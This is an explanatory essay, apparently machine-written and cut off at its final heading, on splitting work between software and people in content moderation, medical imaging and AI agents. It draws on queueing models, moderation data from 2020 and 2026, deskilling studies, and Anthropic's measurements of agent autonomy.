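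The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would set national safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Unless the national standards covered remote staff, the act could leave fewer rules for them than California has now.

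## Who gets the hard cases in content moderation?

Social media companies pass many of their hard cases to contract workers, who may have only a few seconds for each. If there are too few reviewers, the software's first decision stands unless somebody complains. This happened in spring 2020, when the pandemic emptied the companies' offices. It may be happening again at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and is giving much of its review work to language models.

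### How a post reaches a reviewer

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. That is about four million posts per reviewer each month, so people can review only a tiny fraction, and software has to select which ones.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked at Facebook. Programs called classifiers score new posts on how likely they are to break a rule, and the system removes clear violations automatically. Posts that score as suspicious but not as clear violations join queues for human review, as do posts that users report. The queues are divided by language, region and suspected violation. The software puts a post near the front if it looks severe, many people are likely to see it, and a reviewer can decide on it quickly.

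Reviewers may take only jobs that match their skills, such as the languages they read. If no available reviewer has the right skills, the job moves from queue to queue. A reviewer can leave the post up, remove it, or pass it to someone else. An author whose post is removed can appeal.

When the system defers a post to a human reviewer, the post stays up or down based on the software's guess until the reviewer reaches it. The author of a harmless post will probably notice if it is removed, but if a harmful post is left up, there may be nobody who knows to complain.

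### Why deferring one post delays the others

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for handing a case to a person. In a moderation queue, the penalty changes all the time, because each post sent for review makes other posts wait longer.

Lykouris and Weng modeled how software and human reviewers share content moderation. The software immediately keeps or removes each new post, decides whether to add it to the review queue, and picks which waiting post a reviewer sees next. It bases these decisions only on the type of post. The reviewer finds out whether the particular post is harmful and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong. A wrong decision keeps doing harm until a reviewer reverses it or people would have stopped viewing the post.

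Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. The software removes posts above the upper one, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends those in between to people. Lykouris and Weng object that an average score can hide how much is at stake. Suppose there are two kinds of post:

- **An even split.** Half of these posts do one unit of harm for every hour they stay up. Removing one of the other half also does one unit of harm an hour.
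- **A rare threat.** One post in ten does ten units of harm an hour if it stays up. Removing one of the other nine does two units of harm an hour.

The first kind is a toss-up, so a system with fixed thresholds sends it to reviewers. The software should clearly keep up posts of the second kind, because leaving them up does one unit of harm an hour on average and removing them would do 1.8. Such a system may therefore never send them to a reviewer. Yet without review, the second kind does twice as much harm as the first, which averages half a unit an hour.

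Fixed thresholds also don't account for how many posts are waiting. Lykouris and Weng's rule compares the harm that a review could prevent with the number of similar posts in the queue. If users look at a post for 24 hours, a review can prevent 12 units of harm for the first kind and 24 for the second. If the rule gives one unit of harm the same weight as one waiting post, it stops adding posts of the first kind once more than 12 of them are waiting, and posts of the second kind once more than 24 are. The system can therefore ask reviewers about minor doubts when the queue is short, but when the queue is long, it saves their time for posts where a mistake would do the most harm.

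In a simulation where the number of reviewers regularly dropped from nine to two, this rule did almost as well as an ideal planner with the same reviewers. Letting the software decide everything and sending everything to people both did much worse. Three other methods that ignored the length of the queue also did badly.

A little extra work can make waiting times much longer when reviewers are already busy. In an example from Makhijani and colleagues, reviewers at one site had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work, and a post took about three minutes on average to get a decision. Moving another queue to that site raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, and the average time to a decision rose to 22 minutes. A company that cuts staff until its reviewers are never idle should expect similar delays, even without a sudden surge in posts.

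Lykouris and Weng also show that software can keep making the wrong decision about a whole category of posts, because it learns from reviewers' decisions and reviewers see only the posts it sends them. In one simulation, 95% of the posts of a certain kind were harmful. Reviewers never saw any of that kind because another kind always had the longer queue, so the software never learned to remove them. The remedy was to let one post at a time skip the queue if the software was still uncertain about that kind of post. A platform that stops reviewing posts in a language few of its users speak could have the same problem without knowing it.

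Reviewers in the model never make mistakes, which makes any system that sends posts to people look better than it would in practice. The argument about delay doesn't depend on this assumption, because even a perfect reviewer can't prevent harm that occurs while a post waits for review.

### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020, COVID-19 led Facebook and YouTube to send their reviewers home and rely more on software, whether or not the software was good enough. The following months are therefore a natural experiment that shows what the reviewers had been contributing.

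According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, the company could either remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, leaving more harmful ones online, or let software remove unchecked videos, including some harmless ones. It chose the second option. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* reports that YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos between April and June, which YouTube says was more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. Removals more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. These removals included innocent videos of dares and challenges.

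Tubefilter (2020) reports that appeals to YouTube rose from 166,000 to 325,000 from one quarter to the next, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube therefore restored about 162,500 videos, up from about 41,500.

People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the share of all removals that were wrong may be less than half. The restored videos were 1.4% of those removed, so at least that share was wrongly removed. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube wrongly removed 5.7 million videos. The appeals alone can't narrow this range much, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

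YouTube also says that in a normal quarter, its reviewers look at millions of videos that the software has flagged and find that they break no rules. When far fewer reviewers were working, the software probably removed many such videos, and appeals restored only 162,500. Appeals thus seem to have replaced only a small part of the checking that reviewers used to do before removal. YouTube did reduce the harm by assigning extra staff to appeals and, in most cases, by not issuing penalties for videos that no person had reviewed.

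Facebook's numbers suggest the opposite problem, in which harmful posts stayed up. The table shows how many posts Instagram acted on, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and its successor, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020):

| Type of post | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
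| Suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Hate speech | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |

Rosen (2020) explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that Facebook relied heavily on people to review content about suicide and child exploitation. Action on suicide and self-injury content fell by almost four-fifths and then recovered. Over the same months, action on hate speech quadrupled because Facebook had expanded its automatic detection in English and Spanish.

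Automation also extends one reviewer's decision to many more pieces of content, according to Rosen in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). If nobody makes the first decision, the software has nothing to copy, so having one fewer reviewer can result in many fewer removals.

The evidence from Facebook's main site is weaker. Facebook acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. But the number had been 5 million at the end of 2019, so most of the decline came in the first quarter, when reviewers were at work until March. Action on child exploitation rose from 8.6 million posts in the first quarter to 9.5 million in the second.

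The drop on Instagram also doesn't measure what a modest cut in staff would do. Most reviewers were soon working again from home, but Facebook did not want them to look at very graphic material with their families around, so human review in those categories fell much more than the number of reviewers at work would suggest. Facebook also says it still gave priority to the most harmful posts, such as live videos, so the harm may have grown less than the numbers imply. The rise in action on hate speech could include many mistakes. Gizmodo notes that almost nobody could appeal in that quarter.

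The hard cases affected different people on YouTube and Instagram. YouTube uploaders lost harmless videos and had to argue to get them back, while posts about suicide probably stayed up longer on Instagram, where vulnerable people could see them.

### Meta replaces reviewers by choice

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would put more advanced AI in charge of much of its moderation "over the next few years". Each system would take over once it consistently outperformed existing methods, and the company would rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

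Meta's plan only partly follows the usual division between easy and hard cases, because Meta also wants AI to handle scams and drug sales. These are hard for software that learns from past examples, since offenders keep changing their tactics. In 2020, Rosen told journalists that people were needed to keep automation up to date with such changes. Meta now thinks its newer systems adapt faster than people. In early tests, the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

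Meta shifted content review to AI faster than its announcement suggested. By June, AI was already doing half of the work, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wanted language models to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain types of content by the end of the year. That spring, Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026). Those laid off included staff from the teams that deal with abuse of the platforms, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by APC, a group that campaigns on internet rights.

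In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation now depended on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They said that the software handles nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and quickly removes legitimate posts. They also said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One said that even people who know someone at Meta find it "very difficult to get through" to anyone who can help, particularly with a highly nuanced case (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

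These employees can see things that outsiders can't, but they also have colleagues' jobs to defend, and they gave no error rates. The only numbers on the critics' side come from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can count only the takedowns it hears about, and more people may have started reporting them. The count also doesn't show how many of the takedowns were wrong.

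### What an average of 13% leaves out

Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. If this is right, it is a strong argument for the change. Reviewers who decide within seconds make many mistakes, so a person would not necessarily have done better.

But an average can improve while one group of users does much worse. Here is a hypothetical example with a million decisions:

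| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in English | 900,000 | 45,000 (5%) | 36,000 (4%) |
| Posts in other languages | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 7,500 (7.5%) |
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 43,500 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but 50% more in languages other than English, so Meta's figure and the employees' complaint could both be true.

Automation may also help people who write in a language that no reviewer reads, because a fairly good language model may serve them better than having their case passed from queue to queue. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. Finding out whether these users are better off would require separate error rates for each language.

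The average also doesn't measure severity. A system can make fewer mistakes and still do more harm if those mistakes include more death threats left online or more news reports removed during an election. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, an AI that made 20% more decisions would still make about 4% more mistakes overall.

Meta also compares AI with people, but under the old arrangement software took the clear cases and people took the doubtful ones. To know whether the change lowers total risk, Meta would have to compare all the mistakes that remain under each arrangement after reviews and appeals. A wrong removal does little damage if somebody reverses it within an hour, but it may cost a small business weeks of sales if the team that used to correct such mistakes no longer exists.

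The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. These include Portuguese and Polish, but not Turkish, Arabic or Burmese.

### Does automation spare the reviewers?

Moderators look at killings, suicides and child abuse so that other people don't have to. If software could do this instead, that alone might justify some loss of accuracy. Meta's announcement lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks that AI should take over.

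Other parts of the system also send the worst material to human reviewers. Rosen said in 2020 that Facebook was using AI to rank content so that reviewers would spend their time on the most harmful or most widely seen posts. This is a sensible way to protect users, but it means that the posts reviewers see are worse.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Five reviewers each look at 500 posts a day, of which 25 are graphic. Software then takes over 2,000 harmless posts, and the company keeps one reviewer for the remaining 500 and lays off the other four. That reviewer now sees all 125 graphic posts, five times as many as before. If the software also decides 100 of the graphic posts, the reviewer is back to 25 a day. So the outcome depends on whether the software removes graphic posts at about the same rate as harmless ones.

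Platforms do not publish what share of the posts a reviewer sees is graphic, or how that share has changed. The claim that automation concentrates the worst material on the remaining reviewers is based on moderators' testimony and the companies' descriptions of how they rank posts. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has been able to measure the effect.

There is better evidence that the amount of exposure matters. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, surveyed more than 200 moderators. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma, meaning symptoms from witnessing what happened to others. Support from colleagues seemed to help. A single survey can't establish the cause, since people already distressed may find more of the material upsetting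 or remember more of it.

In December 2024, the Guardian reported that a senior hospital psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook in Kenya. They were taking part in a lawsuit against Meta and its contractor Sama, so they are not a random sample, and there was no comparison group. The diagnoses are good evidence that the work can do serious harm, but they don't show how many moderators it harms.

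Pay and contracts affect how well these workers can handle a hard case. Time magazine reported in 2022 that some of Sama's moderators took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Unlike a radiologist, who can recall a woman for another image, a moderator has little time and usually can't ask the author what an unclear post meant. Contractors' staff are also easy to let go, and their knowledge of local slang and politics is lost when they leave.

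Facebook organised the work differently in 2020, when its full-time employees, who normally trained and managed the contract reviewers, took on more of the most severe content while the contractors were at home. Meta's plan to use fewer contractors and strengthen its internal workforce could make this arrangement permanent, and a smaller, better-paid staff with proper psychological care might well do the job better. But employees who spoke to the Guardian say internal teams are shrinking too.

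### A right to have a person look again

If software makes nearly all the first decisions, appeals become the main way for a hard case to reach a person. The Digital Services Act lets platforms use software to remove posts without human involvement, but Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, and it can't be made solely by automated means. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. Small companies are exempt.

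This rule lets platforms automate most of their work while keeping a person for disputed cases, which adds little work. In spring 2020, YouTube removed 35 videos for every appeal it received, so checking the appeals took a small fraction of the work that checking every removal would have taken.

The rule also limits how much Meta can automate in Europe. In its March announcement, Meta promised a human role in appeals against disabled accounts but did not say who would decide appeals about single posts. In the EU, staff must supervise those decisions too. Meta says it gives people the opportunity to appeal, but users outside the EU can't rely on this law.

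A person's involvement doesn't guarantee a careful second look. The act sets no minimum time for each complaint. A reviewer who sees the software's verdict first and has ten seconds to confirm it may agree because of automation bias. Platforms could reduce this risk by hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided, and by assigning reviewers who can read the language of the post.

Appeals also leave out everyone who doesn't complain. Some users don't know they can, and others give up or expect to lose. A harmful post that stays up may draw no complaints if everyone who sees it approves of it.

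Nash and colleagues propose random checks of X-rays that no radiologist reads. Similar checks in content moderation could find some of these mistakes if skilled reviewers sampled both removed posts and posts left up in each language. The software could also learn from the reviewers' decisions in languages where it now sends people very few posts.

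## Do people keep the skill that the hard cases need?

People usually get good at hard cases by first working through many easy ones. If software takes over the easy cases, specialists may fall out of practice and trainees may never learn to handle the hard ones. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The closest evidence, from doctors who worked without AI after getting used to it, is mixed. There is better evidence that people judge cases differently when more of them are abnormal.

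### How automation can wear down the people behind it

Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial plants starts with the work that designers could not automate and left to operators, who watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong.

When automation takes over the easy cases, people lose the practice that routine work gave them. A skilled operator can bring a process to a target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting in both directions. A once-skilled operator who now only watches may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and classroom lessons without practice do not replace that knowledge.

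Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong and they must take unusual actions. This calls for someone more skilled and less busy than usual, but these operators are out of practice and know little about what the plant has been doing. When people ran plants by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process.

The problem may grow from one generation to the next, a prediction that dates from 1983. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it themselves, but their successors will not have had that chance.

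How much practice people lose depends on how often they still handle cases themselves. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience, so operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training. A radiologist who still reads a third of all mammograms gets constant practice, while a driver who has to take over from the car once a year gets almost none. As a machine improves and handles more cases, the people backing it up tend to become less prepared.

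### Colonoscopies without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to spot adenomas. The clinics used the software only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

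The same 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk was surprised and suspects that doctors relied too much on the software, according to Fortune (2025).

The doctors had 28 years' experience on average and were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI, so lack of practice can hardly explain the drop. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when software was helping them.

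But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also differed, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The drop was largest in the two clinics with the highest rates at the start, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

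On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the old rate, though the difference could be due to chance. A busier clinic or a change in patients could explain a drop, since either would lower the rate on all days. The software may also have made up for only part of the doctors' lost attention. Doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy, so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous.

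A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before using AI, the six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients, and after they stopped using it, they found one in 27.2%.

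Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a real loss. Its confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be shifting their skill to other parts of the procedure. With software detecting growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this becomes unsafe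 only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating" and point to aviation, where Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) linked heavy use of automation to weaker manual flying. An autopilot takes away practice more completely than the colonoscopy software did, because the pilot stops flying by hand while it is on. That makes it closer to a machine that handles easy cases alone. But manual flying depends on fine motor skill, which may fade differently from the ability to read an X-ray.

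None of this evidence is about systems that leave the hard cases to people. The colonoscopy software assisted with both easy and hard cases, so the results cannot show what happens to doctors who see only the hard ones.

### When cancers become more common

Removing easy cases also changes the mix of cases that people see. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 60 of them (0.6%) have cancer. If software removes two-thirds of the normal mammograms and none of those showing cancer, radiologists read about 3,370 mammograms, of which 1.8% show cancer, three times the original rate.

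Real software also removes some mammograms with cancer. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated the process on 114,229 American mammograms. When the software removed 67% of them, 1.8% of the rest had cancer, 2.4 times the 0.76% in the full set.

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

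*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It found that rarity changes people's threshold, the amount of evidence they want before they report something. Rarity did not reliably change how well people could tell targets from everything else. Professionals were no less affected than novices, as far as the data could show.

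Radiologists whose normal images go to software should therefore become quicker to suspect cancer. They should miss fewer cancers and recall more healthy women. Two studies of mammograms found this pattern:

| Study | Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Ordinary work, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% |
| Evans and colleagues | Test session, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% |
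| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Original screening, cancers rare | 39% | 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Test session, 50% cancers | 19% | 33% |

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six of the hospital's 14 radiologists later read all 100 in one session. They missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than radiologists had in ordinary work, but only the fall in missed cancers was statistically significant. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six.

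In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand had radiologists reread 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists weren't told how many cancers to expect, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unintentionally lowered their threshold for flagging a mammogram.

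In both studies, the radiologists in the test sessions knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them more willing to raise false alarms. The Swedish test also used different radiologists, who could not see the women's earlier images. The greatest limitation is that going from 1% to 50% is a far larger change than going from 0.6% to 1.8%, and Caruso and colleagues found that larger differences cause larger shifts. It is reasonable to predict that software will shift radiologists' thresholds, but the shift may be small.

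Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Radiologists seldom find out so quickly, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. When people sort items into categories and never get feedback, the effect can reverse, and they broaden the definition of whatever has become rare. This may be why the galaxy sorters in the study by Pesenti and colleagues recognised a smaller share of whichever type was more common. Small studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was easy.

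In the Spanish trial, radiologists read only the images that software had not cleared, and recalls rose, which fits the prediction. But the software also marked suspicious spots on those images, and the trial could not separate the effect of the marks from the effect of removing the cleared images.

A lower threshold might make up for the cancers that software removes, depending on how many mammograms the software removes. In the simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, removing 67% of the mammograms discarded 113 cancers that radiologists had originally found and left 77 that they had missed. Even if radiologists now found all 77, they would find fewer cancers overall than before. Removing only 36% discarded 30 cancers that radiologists had found and left 129 that they had missed, so they would break even by finding about a quarter of those 129. Bernstein and colleagues say that researchers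 still have to measure how many radiologists would find. Another program might also discard fewer cancers.

### How trainees learn what normal looks like

Easy cases teach trainees how much healthy lungs vary, which they need to know to tell whether a faint shadow matters. Easy cases also let trainees work with little help, because a supervisor can check the answer in seconds. In an unclear case, trainees may not find out for months whether their answer was right.

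Nash and colleagues, the UK radiologists who examined automatic reporting of chest X-rays, note that some people consider it harder to call an image normal with confidence than to spot disease. They worry that if software reports the normal X-rays, trainees will not learn this harder skill and experienced radiologists will lose their sense of what is normal. Parikh and Lexa (2026) make the same point about mammograms in *Radiologist burnout*. These are predictions by people who know the work well, but neither paper measured the effect.

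The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found growths in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the rate afterwards was hardly higher than the rate before, and the difference could be due to chance. The software helped these doctors while it was on, but didn't clearly improve or harm their own skill. This is weak evidence, because some of them did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors also examined every patient themselves, unlike trainees whose easy cases go to a machine.

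Nash and colleagues suggest several remedies. Hospitals could keep some easy cases on every radiologist's list, or add normal X-rays at random. Trainees could work through teaching lists that include selected normal images, or write a second report on X-rays the software has cleared.

Giving radiologists random normal images would help trainees more than it would affect the threshold. In the example of 10,000 women, if radiologists also read a tenth of the images that the software had removed, they would read about 660 more images. The share with cancer would fall only from 1.8% to 1.5%, and they would have to read all the images to bring it back to 0.6%. But the 660 images would be useful for teaching, and a trainee who reads them with a supervisor may also catch some of the software's mistakes.

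Teaching lists can show trainees many kinds of normal image in a week and give the right answer straight away. But they should include many more normal images than abnormal ones. If half of the images showed cancer, trainees could learn to suspect it too readily.

To keep radiologists alert, a hospital could also add images with known cancers to their lists. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this and found that it led to no more detected cancers than having two people screen each case.

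### Could specialising make people better?

A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 30 with cancer if the rate is 0.6%. If software removes two-thirds of the normal images and the radiologist still reads 5,000, about 90 of them will show cancer. Seeing three times as many tumours each year could well make the radiologist better at recognising them, especially the unusual ones.

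But this happens only if each radiologist covers more women than before. If the same radiologists share the remaining work equally, each reads about 1,700 images a year and still sees 30 cancers. They have about three times as long for each image, which may help if the hospital doesn't use that time for something else. A hospital that wants specialists therefore has to give the remaining images to fewer people, which leaves fewer radiologists who can step in if the software fails.

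Some evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after they started using AI software, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the software assisted them instead of handling some cases for them.

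Parikh and Lexa warn that reading only hard cases may exhaust radiologists, but they found no study that settles whether it does. In a Chinese survey of 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among those who used AI (40.9%) than among those who did not (38.6%). In another Chinese survey, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. Neither survey tested what happens when software takes the easy cases.

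Hospitals could check whether their own staff keep their skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular work or simulations with the AI off. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators in industrial plants run the process by hand for a short time in each shift.

Hospitals could use Evans and colleagues' method of hiding mammograms with known answers among radiologists' normal cases. They should start before the software arrives so that they have a baseline, and count missed cancers and false alarms separately. If radiologists miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, their threshold for flagging a mammogram has probably shifted. If both kinds of error increase, they are probably losing skill.

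## Does limiting AI agents to routine tasks make them safer?

Limiting an AI agent to routine tasks can prevent some of its worst mistakes, because software can block the most damaging actions. Getting an agent to notice that a routine task has stopped being routine is much harder. The evidence is weakest on how well people handle the cases they take over. A careful new method for testing agents assumes how well human reviewers perform instead of measuring it, and Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals has postponed measuring most outcomes.

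### Limits in the software and limits in the model

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds for late and damaged parcels. The agent has permission to read orders and issue refunds, but not to change prices. It can refund up to $50 at a time, and an employee has to approve anything larger. If a customer reports an injury, the agent should pass the conversation to a person.

The payment system can enforce the refund cap by rejecting a $60 refund, whatever the agent has concluded. But no software rule will catch every report of an injury, so the agent has to recognise that "the charger left a mark on my son's hand" describes an injury.

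Enforced limits fail when the designer did not foresee a problem. A cap of $50 per refund does not stop a thousand refunds of $49, so a shop also needs a daily limit. An action can also be within every limit and still be wrong, such as a $40 refund to the wrong customer. People also switch limits off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs permission to run commands or edit files, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, but users can approve everything in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%.

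A limit that relies on the model to recognise when it applies fails if the model misjudges the situation. In tests of abstention, language models often answer questions they should decline, and a user can make a forbidden request look ordinary. Designers should therefore use limits enforced outside the model to guard against the worst outcomes, and rely on the model's judgement only where a mistake would do little harm.

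### When an easy task turns hard halfway

A program that reads X-rays can decline an image and leave everything as it was, but an agent has often already changed something by the time it abstains. For example, an agent moving a business trip by a day might cancel the old flight and then find that the new one has just sold out. If it abstains then, the traveller has no flight, which is worse than if the agent had never started.

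Errors also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This estimate is pessimistic because an agent can notice and repair some of its mistakes. Even so, a confidence score on the original request is a poor guide to what the agent will find at step 15.

When an agent fails at a task, the person who takes over has to work out what it has already done. Suppose a task takes an employee 30 minutes from scratch but 60 minutes if the agent has already tried and failed, because the employee has to read the log and undo some changes. If the agent completes 80% of tasks, employees spend an average of 12 minutes per task. If it completes only 40%, they spend 36 minutes, and the company would have done better without the agent.

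Designers can make handovers easier. The travel agent could book the new flight before it cancels the old one. More generally, an agent can check everything it needs before the first step that it can't undo, and keep a short record of what it has changed. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each action independently had that chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that it couldn't undo.

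In customer service, a handover can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a shop's agent ends 700 of 1,000 conversations and passes the other 300 to employees. If the shop counts every conversation that never reached a person as solved, it reports a success rate of 70%, even if 100 of those customers gave up. To find out whether the arrangement works, the shop would have to follow up with the customers who never reached an employee and with the 300 who waited for one and perhaps had to explain everything again. Anthropic can't tell from its data whether such arrangements work, because it sees only individual actions by its business customers' agents, not whole conversations. Customer service also accounts for no more than a few percent of those actions, while software engineering accounts for nearly half.

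### When a coding agent stops to ask

With Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions. It had its model Claude classify 500,000 occasions on which the agent stopped and 500,000 on which a user interrupted it. These were the commonest reasons for the agent to stop:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
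| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. So it can tell, to some extent, when it needs help. Anthropic warns against reading too much into this, since the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Few of these stops resemble handing the task over to a person. In most, the agent asks someone already at the keyboard for a preference, a fact or a password, then continues.

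Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also approved more actions in advance. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for software, where people can run the result and see whether it works. Supervising this way would be harder with a legal contract, which takes almost as much expertise to check as to write.

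Among agents that other companies build with Anthropic's models, hard tasks got less human supervision than easy ones. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly labeled actions as having human involvement. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so people tend to stop doing it on the tasks where an agent is most likely to go wrong.

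### How long a task can an agent do alone?

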